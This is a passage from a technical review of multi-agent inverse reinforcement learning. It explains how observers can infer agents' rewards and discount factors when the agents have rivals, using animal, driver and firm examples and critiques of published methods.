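Tian and colleagues then generated 100 pairs of routes by agents that distorted probabilities, and tried to recover the rewards, the distortion and the levels. The method identified the level correctly 86 per cent of the time for one agent and 92 per cent for the other, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The correlation between inferred and true rewards averaged 0.88, against 0.54 for a simpler method.

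The simpler method ignored risk attitudes, didn't model levels of reasoning and treated the other agent's route as known in advance, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered. The test also favoured the paper's method, because the simulated agents reasoned exactly as that method assumes. The paper fixes the discount factor, and the γ it infers is the distortion of probabilities.

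In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) applied a version without risk attitudes to real drivers, again with γ given. They fitted it to 30 recordings of one car merging in front of or behind another, then tried to reproduce 15 more. The model matched 93 per cent of the drivers' decisions about whether to yield. A model with every driver at level 1 matched 73 per cent, and one with one driver as leader and the other as follower matched 60 per cent.

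The rewards inferred for the drivers also differed between the models. When the levels were free to vary, the driver with right of way seemed to care mostly about progress and comfort, and the merging driver about safety as well. When everyone was at level 1, both seemed to care mostly about safety and comfort. Nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, so the only evidence for the first set is that it came with better predictions, which were tested on only 15 recordings. The method also assumes that a driver stays at one level throughout, although Tian and colleagues noticed that some drivers seemed to compete for dominance at the start.

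### Agents that learn about each other as they act

Two animals that have never met can't know each other's policies, but each may learn from what the other does. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, model this for teammates. The observer starts with a list of reward functions an agent might attribute to its partner. After each of the partner's actions, the model updates the probability of each reward function by Bayes' rule. The observer then averages over the behaviour the agent would have expected from its partner at that moment and solves a one-agent problem for the agent's reward. The same approach could apply to a monkey working out whether a rival is a thief.

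Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rescue in which a medic and an explorer had to find victims and evacuate them together. They used 16 runs of 25 steps. The agents planned two steps ahead, and the method inferred their reward weights but not γ.

The results depended heavily on the list of possible reward functions. When the observer assumed that each agent believed its partner wanted the opposite of what the partner really wanted, the inferred weights never converged. When the list left out the partner's true reward function but included similar ones, the method produced behaviour close to the original. It also reproduced the behaviour of agents that began the task unsure of each other's goals.

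The method was less successful at recovering the rewards. The medic's true weights were 0.63 for evacuating victims and 0.03 for waiting, but it inferred about 0.26 and 0.23. The estimates were just as far off when the observer used the partner's true reward function, so misjudging the partner was not the main cause. The medic has to wait for the explorer before it can evacuate anyone, so its behaviour may not show clearly which of the two it values.

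### When the rival's policy changes

The main objection to treating a rival as part of the environment is that, unlike the weather, a rival may respond to what the focal agent does. An inferred reward can then fit all the data and still fail to predict what happens in new conditions.

Suppose an experimenter moves the platforms so that going to the banana first lowers the monkey's reward by 3 instead of 1. With the 10 per cent risk of theft measured earlier, starting with the banana is now worth 17.88 and starting with the corn 18.64, so the model predicts that the monkey will switch to the corn. But switching would leave bananas unguarded, which gives the rival a better reason to steal. If the risk rises to 20 per cent, starting with the corn is worth only 16.68 and starting with the banana 17.78. The monkey then does better by continuing to take the banana first, so the prediction is wrong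 even though the observer had the right reward and γ.

The inferred reward may also be wrong in a way that shows only when the rival changes. Fu and colleagues demonstrate this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach an intersection and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1, but if both go straight, each loses 10. In their data, one driver always swerved and the other always went straight. Their method inferred that the first simply liked swerving and the second liked going straight. This explains the data perfectly, but it predicts that the first driver would still swerve against an opponent who always swerved, even though that driver would gain by going straight. Similarly, a subordinate monkey that always leaves the banana to a dominant one could appear to prefer corn.

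Fu and colleagues also measured how much such errors reduce earnings in simulated auctions. They inferred a bidder's reward from an auction with three rivals, then lowered how much the rivals were willing to pay. A bidder who knew the true reward could earn 0.464 on average in the new auction. A bidder using a flexible reward function learned by a neural network earned 0.366, no better than the 0.386 from repeating the old bidding strategy. When the method was given the rules of the auction and had to learn only how much the bidder valued the item, the bidder earned 0.458. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend either restricting the form of the reward or observing the same agent against different opponents.

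The objection has much less force when the observer only wants to explain behaviour in the conditions they observed. If the rival's policy depends only on the state and stays the same, the averaged transitions correctly describe what each of the focal agent's actions leads to, whether the rival is clever, mistaken or acting out of habit. The observer also doesn't have to assume that the two agents are in equilibrium, which is an advantage because some Norwegian fishing boats did not seem to be in equilibrium.

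An early experiment appears to show the one-agent approach failing even in these conditions. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) compares two methods of recovering one player's reward in a two-player game, with γ fixed at 0.9. One method treats the opponent as part of the environment. The other assumes that both players are in equilibrium, and its estimates were much closer to the true reward. When simulated players planned their play with the two sets of rewards, the one using the equilibrium rewards won between 62 and 100 per cent of the games that had a winner.

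Lin and colleagues suggest that the one-agent method failed to capture information about the equilibrium. Both methods had the players' exact policies, so the averaged transitions did not cause the problem. But the equilibrium method also assumed, correctly, that one player's gain was the other's loss, so it could use the opponent's choices as evidence about the first player's reward, while the one-agent method used only the first player's choices. That evidence would have been misleading if the opponent had wanted something else, as a rival monkey might if it prefers corn.

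## Treating rivals as players in equilibrium

When an experimenter moves the platforms, a rival that prefers corn will respond differently from one that prefers the banana. To predict the response, the observer has to infer the rival's reward function as well as the agent's. The usual approach assumes that the agents are in equilibrium, meaning that each agent's policy is a best response to the other's.

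### What equilibrium implies about rewards

Suppose two monkeys choose at the same time between a rich feeding site and a poor one, and neither can safely eat alone. Each gets 3 if both go to the rich site, 1 if both go to the poor site, and 0 if they split up. The payoffs are those of a coordination game, the stag hunt, that Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use as an example. The observer sees both monkeys go to the rich site every time. If this is a Nash equilibrium, neither monkey can gain by going to the poor site alone, so

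r(rich, rich) ≥ r(poor, rich)

where the monkey's own choice comes first and its partner's second. The observer gets one such inequality for each monkey and learns nothing else.

In a Markov game, a change of action can also affect the future. Let V_i(s) be the value of state s to agent i when everyone follows the observed policies. Then for every state s and action a_i,

Σ π_j(a_j|s) [ r_i(s,a_i,a_j) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a_i,a_j) V_i(s′) ] ≤ V_i(s)

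The outer sum runs over the rival's actions and the inner one over next states. The left-hand side is the value of taking a_i once and then returning to the observed policy. It equals V_i(s) for any action the agent actually takes. Checking one-step changes is enough, because if none of them raises the agent's value, no change over more steps does either.

For a given γ, V_i is a weighted sum of the rewards, so these inequalities are linear in the rewards and a computer can solve them easily. But the observer needs γ to write them down, because a best response for a patient agent may not be one for an impatient agent.

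### Why so many rewards fit

Two agents with 10 states and 3 actions each have 180 rewards between them, because each agent's reward can depend on both actions. The equilibrium supplies only 60 conditions. In the feeding example, the inequality says nothing about what either monkey would get if its partner went to the poor site. Freihaut and Ramponi give two alternative sets of rewards that also fit the observed behaviour:

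| Rewards to each monkey | Both at rich site | Alone at rich site | Alone at poor site | Both at poor site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rich site always better | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Splitting up also stable | 2 | −1 | 2 | −10 |

Under the true rewards, going to the poor site together is also an equilibrium. It is not an equilibrium under either alternative, and the rewards in the last row create a new one in which one monkey goes to each site. Someone who used the last row's rewards to predict behaviour in a new place might expect the monkeys to separate, although both would actually get nothing if they did.

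Such a mistake can lead to larger losses when its effects last. In the 2025 version of their paper, Freihaut and Ramponi construct a game in which two players each receive 1 at every later step if they choose the same action on the first step, and nothing at later steps if they choose different actions. The observer sees one equilibrium in which the players match, and infers rewards that fit it perfectly but also make mismatching an equilibrium. If the players then mismatch, either could have gained on the order of 1/(1−γ) by switching actions, which is about 10 when γ = 0.9 and 50 when γ = 0.98.

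More data does not remove this ambiguity. Freihaut and Ramponi calculate how many observations are enough to estimate the set of compatible rewards when the players do not randomise. They assume a simulator in which the observer can pick any state and any combination of actions and see what happens next. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of draws is

γ² r_max² × (number of states) × (number of joint actions) / ((1−γ)⁴ ε²)

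Here r_max is the largest possible reward. The tolerated error ε is the most that any player could gain by changing its policy when everyone acts on the estimated rewards. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.98 multiplies the number by about 740, and each additional player with three actions triples it. Nobody has such a simulator for monkeys, and having one would only let the observer find the compatible set more accurately. That set includes both of the false alternatives in the table.

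Freihaut and Ramponi suggest keeping only rewards compatible with every equilibrium of the true game. This would exclude both alternatives, but the observer would have to know all the equilibria, including those the agents never play, and computing even one can be infeasible in a large game.

The ambiguity matters less in some simple tasks. Freihaut and Ramponi simulated two agents crossing a three-by-three grid to reach their goals, then inferred rewards from a single equilibrium. After they added an obstacle, agents that planned with the inferred rewards did better than agents that followed a policy copied from the original behaviour, which left one agent unable to reach its goal.

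### What occasional mistakes reveal

In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every agent makes a softmax choice based on the others' actual choice probabilities. The advantage of this model is that the frequency of the worse choice shows how much worse it is, so a monkey that sometimes goes to the poor site reveals more than one that never does.

In an example from Freihaut and Ramponi, the players have the same rewards but different temperatures, σ = 2 and σ = 1. With the true rewards in the table, the noisier monkey goes to the rich site 78 per cent of the time and the other 89 per cent. Let x be the advantage of the rich site when the partner is there, and y the advantage of the poor site when the partner is there. The log-odds of each monkey's choice, multiplied by its temperature, give

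0.89x − 0.11y = 2 log(0.78/0.22) = 2.53

0.78x − 0.22y = log(0.89/0.11) = 2.09

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, which are the correct values. The observer can therefore reject the two false alternatives, which have x = 2 with y = −1 and x = 0 with y = −9. The four separate rewards remain unknown because the choices depend only on the two differences. The example also assumes the observer knows that the monkeys share their rewards and knows each monkey's temperature. If the temperatures were equal, both monkeys would choose the rich site equally often and the two equations would be the same.

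In general, an agent's softmax choices depend on its reward averaged over the rival's actions, so an observer who knows γ can recover at most that average. With 10 states and 3 actions per agent, an agent has 90 rewards, one for each state and pair of actions, but only 30 average rewards. These averages are also subject to the ambiguity that affects a lone agent's rewards.

A second rival can help in the same way as a second environment. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that an observer can recover an agent's average reward up to a constant if the agent faces two rivals whose behaviour leads to sufficiently different transitions. The observer must know the discount factors, and each action must bring the same average reward with either rival. The second condition could hold if the rivals steal only food left for later, and do so at different rates. It would fail if one of them also took a share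 of the food as the monkey ate.

To recover more than the average, the observer needs an assumption about how the rival's action affects the reward. The observer could assume, for example, that the reward is the sum of one part that depends on the agent's own action and another that depends on the rival's. This would fit a monkey that dislikes having a dominant animal on the banana platform equally wherever the monkey itself is, but not one that minds only when they are on the same platform.

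With noisy play, the observer needs a lot of data to estimate the log-odds of a very rare action. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of draws needed under QRE has an extra factor of 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the lowest probability of any action in any state. If this probability falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the bound rises ten-thousandfold, although the number actually needed may rise much less.

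### Inferring payoffs when one player's gain is the other's loss

The equations are more useful in a zero-sum game, where both players' choices are evidence about the same payoffs, as in the simulated soccer example. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) work out when this evidence is enough to infer those payoffs.

Suppose a jay hides food in one of two places. A thief that did not see the jay hide it then searches one of them. If the thief finds the food, it gains θ at the first place or 1 at the second, and the jay loses the same amount. Otherwise, neither gains or loses anything. Both birds have σ = 1. Over many trials, the thief searches the first place 52.2 per cent of the time and the jay hides food there 36.2 per cent of the time.

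Searching the first place brings the thief 0.362θ on average, and searching the second brings it 0.638. The difference must equal its log-odds of choosing the first place:

0.362θ − 0.638 = log(0.522/0.478) = 0.088

The jay loses 0.522θ on average by hiding food in the first place and 0.478 by hiding it in the second, so

−(0.522θ − 0.478) = log(0.362/0.638) = −0.567

The thief's equation gives θ = 2.01 and the jay's gives θ = 2.00. Their agreement is a check on the model, because the two estimates would usually differ if the game were not zero-sum or if one bird were not responding to the other.

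These frequencies have to be quite accurate. With 100 trials, a 95 per cent confidence interval for θ would run from about 1.2 to 2.8. With 10,000 trials, it would run from about 1.9 to 2.1.

An observer who knows θ can predict how both birds would respond to a change. Suppose the food at the first place becomes twice as valuable, so that θ = 4. In the new equilibrium, the jay hides food there only 19 per cent of the time, and the thief searches there 49 per cent of the time, slightly less than before, even though the food is worth more. An observer who treated the jay as part of the environment would wrongly expect it to keep hiding food there 36 per cent of the time, and would predict that the thief searches there 69 per cent of the time.

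### When the equations have a unique solution

Liao and colleagues extend this calculation to larger games by writing each payoff as a weighted sum of known features:

Q(a,b) = θ₁φ₁(a,b) + … + θ_dφ_d(a,b)

Let μ and ν be the choice probabilities of the player who gains Q and the player who loses it. Comparing each action with action 1 gives

Σ ν(b) [Q(a,b) − Q(1,b)] = σ log[μ(a)/μ(1)]

Σ μ(a) [Q(a,b) − Q(a,1)] = −σ log[ν(b)/ν(1)]

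The sum in the first line runs over b and the sum in the second over a. Once the observer has estimated μ and ν from the recorded choices, these equations are linear in the weights θ. If the players have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations.

The weights are identified exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank d, which means that no change in the weights leaves every equation satisfied. Having at least d equations is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the second place in the jay example is worth an unknown amount κ instead of 1. The two equations become

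0.362θ − 0.638κ = 0.088

0.522θ − 0.478κ = 0.567

The matrix has rank 2, and the solution is θ ≈ 2 and κ ≈ 1. But if the two places were equally valuable, both birds would choose each place half the time, and both equations would reduce to θ = κ. The observer could not tell whether each place was worth 1 or 10.

If the rank is too low, Liao and colleagues report every set of weights within a size limit that fits the data, allowing a margin for sampling error. If the rank is high enough, they estimate the weights by least squares and prove that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations.

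They tested both cases in simulations with 1,000 to 1,000,000 observations, repeating each test 100 times. With two weights and players who had four and six actions, the estimates approached the true weights at about the predicted rate. With six weights and six actions per player, there were ten equations, but they still did not identify the weights. More data made the predictions of behaviour more accurate but did not correct the estimates. An observer who judged the second model by how well it predicted choices in the same game would not have noticed that its payoffs were wrong.

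### Turning long-run values into rewards

Finding the jay's food may also affect what the thief can get later. If the game has several steps, the linear system therefore gives Q values, not immediate rewards. Liao and colleagues solve the system at each step to get the Q values, and use those values and the choice probabilities to calculate the value V of each state. They then estimate the transition probabilities from the data and subtract the future:

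r(s,a,b) = Q(s,a,b) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a,b) V(s′)

Here V is the value at the next step, and the discount factor γ appears only in this last calculation. Suppose finding food at the first place has a Q value of 2 to the thief and leads to a state worth 1.5. The immediate reward is then 0.65 if γ = 0.9, 1.25 if γ = 0.5, and 2 if γ = 0. All three pairs of reward and γ explain the thief's choices equally well, so the observer has the same problem as with a lone agent.

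A known final step could again reveal γ if the reward stayed the same throughout. If the Q value were 0.65 on the last step and 2 on the step before, γ would be (2 − 0.65)/1.5 = 0.9. Liao and colleagues instead take γ as given, although the rewards in their simulated game were the same at every step.

That game had four states, five actions for each player and six steps. When the number of observations rose from 10,000 to 100,000, the error in the predicted behaviour fell by 66 per cent, close to what the square-root rule implies. The error in the estimated rewards fell by 41 per cent overall, and by only 8 per cent between 50,000 and 100,000 observations. The results are therefore much better evidence for the method's predictions of behaviour than for its reward estimates, although Liao and colleagues take them as confirmation that the method is statistically consistent.

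### Other kinds of equilibrium

Many games are not zero-sum, and the agents in them may not even be playing a Nash equilibrium. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, developed a separate method for each of five possibilities:

- players who cooperate to maximise their total reward
- the Nash equilibrium with the highest total reward
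- the correlated equilibrium with the highest total reward, where players coordinate their choices, as drivers do at a traffic light
- an adversarial equilibrium, in which players are opponents even if their gains and losses do not exactly cancel
- a coordination equilibrium, in which each player gets its best outcome by coordinating with the other.

The observer has to know which equilibrium applies, and Lin and colleagues say that this cannot be worked out from the players' actions. Suppose two fishers each take a small catch and earn 3. If they are in a Nash equilibrium of a one-off game, neither could earn more than 3 by taking a large catch alone. If they are cooperating to maximise their total earnings, a large catch could earn one fisher 5, as long as it left the other with no more than 1. The same small catches can therefore come from fishers who would gain nothing by overfishing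 or from fishers who are giving up a large gain.

Lin and colleagues also suggest when it is worth modelling the other agents as players. In an ordinary stock market, so many traders are active that their actions largely cancel out, and one trader can treat the rest as part of the environment. Where a few traders dominate, as in cryptocurrency markets when the paper appeared, each has to consider how the others will respond. By this reasoning, a model of a monkey with a single rival nearby should treat that rival as a player.

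### Methods for larger problems

Listing a condition for every state and action becomes impractical when there are many states. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used neural networks instead. One set of networks learns to distinguish recorded behaviour from simulated behaviour, while a second set, which controls the simulated agents, learns to make the two harder to tell apart. The method recovers the reward functions from the first set. It models the agents as playing a form of softmax equilibrium. Training two sets of networks against each other can be difficult.

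Multi-agent inverse Q-learning, the method Haynam and colleagues use to learn averaged Q values, avoids that contest by fitting only one function per agent. The softmax formula turns each agent's Q function into a policy, and the soft Bellman equation turns it into an average reward. Training raises the inferred rewards of the recorded actions and keeps down the value of the states that the simulated agents visit. Without this second part, the method could make the recorded behaviour look good just by assigning a high value to everything.

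In the gem-collecting simulation, two agents got a reward of 1 for each gem of their own colour, and could also cooperate to collect purple gems worth six times as much. The two cooks each got a reward of 10 for every onion soup they delivered. The four cars at the intersection got a reward of 2 for arriving and −4 for a collision. The table shows the agents' average reward under each method's learned policies.

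| Task | Recorded experts | Haynam and colleagues | Q-learning without averaging | Yu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gems (each agent) | 14.42 | 13.05 | 11.45 | 2.04 |
| Cooking | 24.3 | 13.23 | 8.48 | 0.01 |
| Driving | 1.72 | 1.71 | 0.31 | −1.62 |

The adversarial method did badly everywhere. The new method improved on Q-learning that did not average over the other agents' actions by only 14 per cent for gems and 56 per cent for cooking, where the cooks still earned little more than half as much as the experts. It also learned faster, settling after 4,000 to 13,000 episodes, compared with 31,000 to 45,000 without averaging.

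The squared error of its inferred rewards was 3 to 300 times smaller than that of the other methods. But the choices constrain only each agent's average reward, as in any QRE. To get a reward for every combination of actions, the method has to choose one of the many functions with the right average, which it does partly with a penalty added for that purpose. That choice may not be as good in another task. The experts were trained programs, not people or animals, and Haynam and colleagues note that human biases may not fit the softmax model.

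None of these methods estimates the discount factor γ. Lin et al. and Freihaut and Ramponi include it in the definition of the game, while the methods of Yu et al., Haynam et al. and Liao et al. require its value as an input. If the assumed γ is wrong, these methods can still reproduce the behaviour by inferring incorrect rewards.

### When there is more than one equilibrium

A QRE does not always remove the problem of multiple equilibria. Freihaut and Ramponi present it as unique, which is true in zero-sum games, but in other games it is guaranteed to be unique only if choices are noisy enough. If both monkeys in the feeding example have σ = 1, there is one QRE, in which each goes to the rich site 94 per cent of the time. If both have σ = 0.2, there are three QREs, in which the monkeys go to the rich site almost always, 17 per cent of the time, and less than 1 per cent of the time, respectively.

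An observer can infer the wrong rewards if the data mix these equilibria. Suppose half of the pairs in a population with σ = 0.2 have settled on the rich site and half on the poor one. An observer who pools the data finds that monkeys choose each site about half the time. The QRE equation then gives x ≈ y, so the observer concludes that the two sites are about equally good, even though eating together is worth three times as much at the rich site.

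The observer could detect the mistake from the pairs' joint choices. In a single equilibrium where each monkey chose independently and went to each site half the time, half of all pairs would split up, whereas almost none do in the mixture. This pattern does not prove that there are several equilibria, because both monkeys may have seen an eagle near one site when the observer did not. In that case, the state should include the eagle.

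If the observer can tell the pairs apart, it is best to estimate each pair's choice probabilities separately. Having several equilibria can then help, because each gives different information about the rewards. The pairs that have settled on the poor site show how much worse it is to leave a partner there, which gives y ≈ 1. The pairs at the rich site could in principle be used to estimate x in the same way, but at σ = 0.2 a monkey whose partner goes there would choose the poor site only about once in 3 million trials. An experimenter could learn more by making the rich site less attractive, so that the monkeys sometimes left it.

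If there are too few trials per pair, the observer can instead treat each pair's equilibrium as a hidden variable and infer it, much as with a monkey's unknown level of reasoning. This requires finding all the equilibria for each set of rewards considered, which may be possible for two monkeys at two sites but not in a large game.

### When the agents are still learning

Equilibrium is a more plausible assumption for rivals that have met many times than for strangers. Suppose the jay in the earlier example has not yet learned where the thief tends to look, so it hides food in each place half the time. The thief knows this and searches the first place 62 per cent of the time, which is the correct softmax response when θ = 2. The thief's equation gives θ = 2, but the jay's gives θ = 0.61. An observer who assumed equilibrium and fitted both equations by least squares would get 1.15, which is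 wrong for both birds.

The disagreement between the equations shows that something is wrong, but not which bird's equation to trust. Comparing early trials with late ones would help. If the jay's choices change over time while the thief keeps responding correctly to them, the observer can treat the jay as part of the environment and use only the thief's equation. If both birds' choices stop changing, the observer can discard the early trials. If neither approach works, the observer can use level-k reasoning to model agents that respond to each other without having reached equilibrium.

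An agent's learning can itself be evidence about its rewards, since agents tend to repeat actions that were rewarded. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) infer a reward function from changes in a single agent's policy. They assume that the agent follows a standard learning rule, in which a reward R received after t steps changes the policy in proportion to αγ^tR, where α is the learning rate. The observer has to know both α and γ, because a small change late in a trial could mean a small reward, a low γ or slow learning.

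The observer also has to estimate a policy that keeps changing. Sivakumar and colleagues group successive trials and treat the policy as constant within each group. Larger groups contain more data but mix more policies, and the paper's error bound reflects both effects.

Applying this idea to rivals would be harder, because each agent's policy would change partly in response to the other's learning. A jay may begin to avoid the first place because it has lost food there several times, or because the thief has just begun to search it more often. The observer would need a record of what each bird did and received on every trial, and a learning rule for both. For wild animals, it is often more practical to wait until their behaviour stops changing and then check whether it looks like an equilibrium, since behaviour can be stable without being one.

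## Using rivals to identify discount factors

The equilibrium methods take γ as given, but a rival can help an observer estimate it by providing an exclusion restriction. If the rival changes an agent's expected future rewards but not its current ones, the agent's response shows how much it values future rewards.

Take the monkey that chooses between corn worth 1 and a banana worth B, where going to the banana first costs an extra k in travel. A rival takes whichever food the monkey leaves for later with probability h. With σ = 1, the monkey's log-odds of starting with the corn are

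k − (B − 1) + γ(1−h)(B − 1)

The table shows a monkey with k = 1, B = 5 and γ = 0.9 in three kinds of trial.

| Trial | Log-odds of starting at the nearer platform | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Corn on both platforms, alone | 1.00 | 73% |
| Corn nearer, banana farther, alone | 0.60 | 65% |
| The same, with a rival (h = 0.2) | −0.12 | 47% |

An observer who has measured h can calculate k, B and γ from these choices. With corn on both platforms, B is 1 and the log-odds equal k, so k = 1. The rival lowers the log-odds by 0.72, which must equal γh(B − 1), so γ(B − 1) = 0.72/0.2 = 3.6. Substituting k = 1 and γ(B − 1) = 3.6 into the second row gives B − 1 = 4, so γ = 3.6/4 = 0.9. The calculation works because the rival affects the second food but not the reward from the first.

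### The payoff equation with a rival

Economists have worked out this idea for competing firms. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, extend the lone agent's payoff equation to games in which each firm has its own discount factor. They average over the rivals' choice probabilities, just as an observer does when treating a rival as part of the environment:

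Σ π_j(a_j|s) r_i(s,a_i,a_j) = log[π_i(a_i|s)/π_i(a₀|s)] − γ_i D_i(s,a_i)

The reference action a₀ is usually staying out of the market, and its reward is known. D_i is again the difference the action makes to the firm's future, now computed with the averaged transitions.

Having a rival complicates the left-hand side. A rival that operated last year is more likely to operate this year, so the firm's average reward depends on the rival's past even if its profit depends only on whether the rival operates now. The observer therefore can't set the left-hand sides equal in two states where the rival has different histories. The observer first has to separate the firm's profit when the rival operates from its profit when the rival doesn't.

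Hao and colleagues identify discount factors by assuming that rivals' past actions are irrelevant to current profit. A bakery, for example, would lose the same trade to the café across the road whether the café opened last year or last week. This is plausible for many firms, but it fails if the café builds up a loyal clientele over time.

### Two firms deciding whether to operate

Suppose two firms decide each year whether to operate. Let x be 1 if the focal firm operated last year and 0 if it did not, and let y be the same for the rival. The rival operates this year with probability p(x,y). The focal firm earns nothing if it stays out and r(a,x) if it operates, where a is 1 if the rival operates too and 0 if it does not. Next year's state is this year's pair of actions, so the focal firm's log-odds of operating are

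L(x,y) = [1 − p(x,y)] g(0,x) + p(x,y) g(1,x)

g(a,x) = r(a,x) + γA(a), where A(a) = V(1,a) − V(0,a)

A(a) is how much better off the firm will be next year if it operates this year, because it will not have to pay to enter.

For each x, the two values of y give two equations, which the observer can solve for g(0,x) and g(1,x) if the rival's past affects its present choice. The observer can then find the profits if γ is known. But any γ still fits the observed behaviour, as it does for a lone agent, so finding γ requires a further restriction.

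One that Hao and colleagues propose is that a firm's adjustment costs, such as the cost of entering a market, do not depend on what its rivals do. An oven costs a new bakery the same whether or not the café opens. In the two-firm game, however, the saving from not having to enter is

r(a,1) − r(a,0) = g(a,1) − g(a,0)

and γ has cancelled. The observer can check whether the saving is the same for both values of a, but the answer will be the same at every γ. The restriction could be more useful if a firm's past had longer effects, for example if its experience built up over several years.

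The observer can still find γ by learning from another source, such as prices and sales, how much the rival reduces current profit. If the reduction is c, then

g(1,x) − g(0,x) = −c + γ[A(1) − A(0)]

Suppose the focal firm earns 0.5 alone and −0.5 against the rival, so that c = 1. It pays 2 to enter and has γ = 0.9. The rival operates with probability 0.9 if it operated last year and 0.1 if it did not. The focal firm then operates this often:

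| Focal firm last year | Rival stayed out last year | Rival operated last year |
|---|---|---|
| Operated | 81% | 56% |
| Stayed out | 36% | 15% |

In the first row, the log-odds fall from 1.43 to 0.25 as the rival's probability of operating rises by 0.8. A rival certain to operate would therefore lower them by 1.18/0.8 = 1.48 compared with one certain to stay out. Lost profit this year accounts for 1 of this, and the future accounts for the remaining 0.48.

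The observer can calculate A from the same table. This rival ignores the focal firm's past, so a firm that stays out this year has the same future whether or not it operated last year. A is therefore the log of the ratio of the two rows' chances of staying out. This gives log(0.64/0.19) = 1.20 if the rival stays out and log(0.85/0.44) = 0.66 if it operates, a difference of about 0.53. Dividing 0.48 by 0.53 gives γ = 0.9.

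This estimate depends heavily on c. If the rival actually reduced current profit by 1.1, the same choices would imply γ = 0.71.

If the rival responded to the focal firm's past, A would depend on γ and the equation could have several solutions. Hao and colleagues prove that each restriction gives a polynomial equation whose degree is at most the number of states, so a model with four states has at most four solutions. One of them is always γ = 1, which the model excludes.

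### Rivals that differ only in how long they stay

With three or more firms, the observer can compare two rivals that do equal harm today but have different prospects. Hao and colleagues call rivals exchangeable if swapping their actions leaves the focal firm's current profit unchanged. Let g(1,0,x) be the value of g when only the first rival operates, and g(0,1,x) its value when only the second does. Current profit is the same in both cases, so it cancels:

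g(1,0,x) − g(0,1,x) = γ[A(1,0) − A(0,1)]

Suppose a bakery faces either a chain store or a market stall, each of which reduces its profit by 1 in every year it operates. The chain store has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, the stall has a 20 per cent chance, and neither returns once it has gone. If the bakery plans to stay open and has a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its expected discounted loss is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.3 against the chain store but only 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.2) = 1.2 against the stall. A patient baker will therefore be more reluctant to open against the chain store. With γ = 0, both losses are 1, so a baker who ignores the future will treat the two rivals alike.

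If the rivals behaved the same way, both sides of the equation would be zero and we would learn nothing from the comparison. The restriction would be false if the chain store were closer to the bakery or sold more similar bread, because it would then take more trade today.

Hao and colleagues tested these restrictions on a simulated market with three firms, whose discount factors were 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The firms also had different costs. For each of the first two firms, the true discount factor was the only one that satisfied all the equations from exchangeability, and the results for the third were similar.

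They report the same success for independent adjustment costs, which is hard to reconcile with the two-firm game, where γ cancels. In the simulated market too, a firm's past affects only its entry cost and its rivals' choices, so γ should cancel for the same reason.

When several values of γ remain possible, assumptions about the shape of the reward function may exclude some of them. For example, if profit cannot fall as conditions improve, the observer can reject any γ that implies it does. In a simulation of a single firm with γ = 0.95, Hao and colleagues found that this assumption limited γ to between 0.10 and 0.95, while a restriction on the curvature of profit limited it to between 0.69 and 0.95. The upper limits are surprising, because an inequality that holds strictly at the true γ should also hold at slightly higher values. In the three-firm market, assuming that profit falls when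 more rivals operate gave only an upper limit of 1.

### Searching over a single number

An observer who can write the reward as a weighted sum of known features can estimate γ more directly. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018), in *Joint analysis of the discount factor and payoff parameters*, use the fact that the predicted log-odds are linear in the weights for given γ and choice probabilities. For a range of γ values from 0 to 1, the observer fits the weights by least squares and records the remaining error between the predictions and the data. The estimate is the γ with the smallest error.

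The observer searches over a single number, γ, however many weights there are, and so can check the whole range without getting stuck at a poor solution. If the bottom of the curve is flat, the data cannot determine γ.

Komarova and colleagues also prove that some arbitrary choices about rewards do not affect the estimate of γ. Economists cannot use firms' choices to estimate both the cost of entering a market and the scrap value recovered on leaving it, so they often set the scrap value to zero. In simulations with a true scrap value of 0.1, assuming 0 or 0.2 instead hardly changed the estimates of γ but shifted the estimated entry cost by about 0.1.

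Komarova and colleagues simulated a game between two firms, each earning 1.2 when it operated alone and nothing when both operated, with γ = 0.9. They generated 10,000 data sets at each sample size. The average estimate of γ was about 0.83 with 100 observations and 0.90 with 10,000. *Joint Analysis of the Discount Factor and Payoff Parameters* (Komarova, Sanches and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version written for games, used up to 100,000 observations. At that size, the estimates averaged 0.900 with a standard deviation of 0.000.

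These results look better than the game should allow. A firm's log-odds depend on a constant, the rival's probability of operating, and whether the firm is new, so its choices supply only three numbers. There are four unknowns: the profit alone, the profit with the rival, the entry cost and γ. Differences in behaviour between two firms with the same rewards could supply the missing information. Without such differences, every γ would fit.

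The spread of the estimates is also odd. When the sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000, the standard deviation shrank by a factor of 7 to 18, whereas ordinary sampling error would shrink about threefold. A single run in 10,000 that missed by 0.9 would produce a standard deviation of 0.009, close to the smallest reported at that sample size, so nearly all the runs must have returned almost exactly 0.9. This could reflect how the search was set up more than the information in the data.

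### The patience of cement makers

In their application to real firms, Komarova and colleagues had information that the simulated game lacked. They used data that the economist Stephen Ryan had collected on American makers of Portland cement from 1980 to 1998. Ryan had studied how the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which tightened pollution rules, affected competition in the industry.

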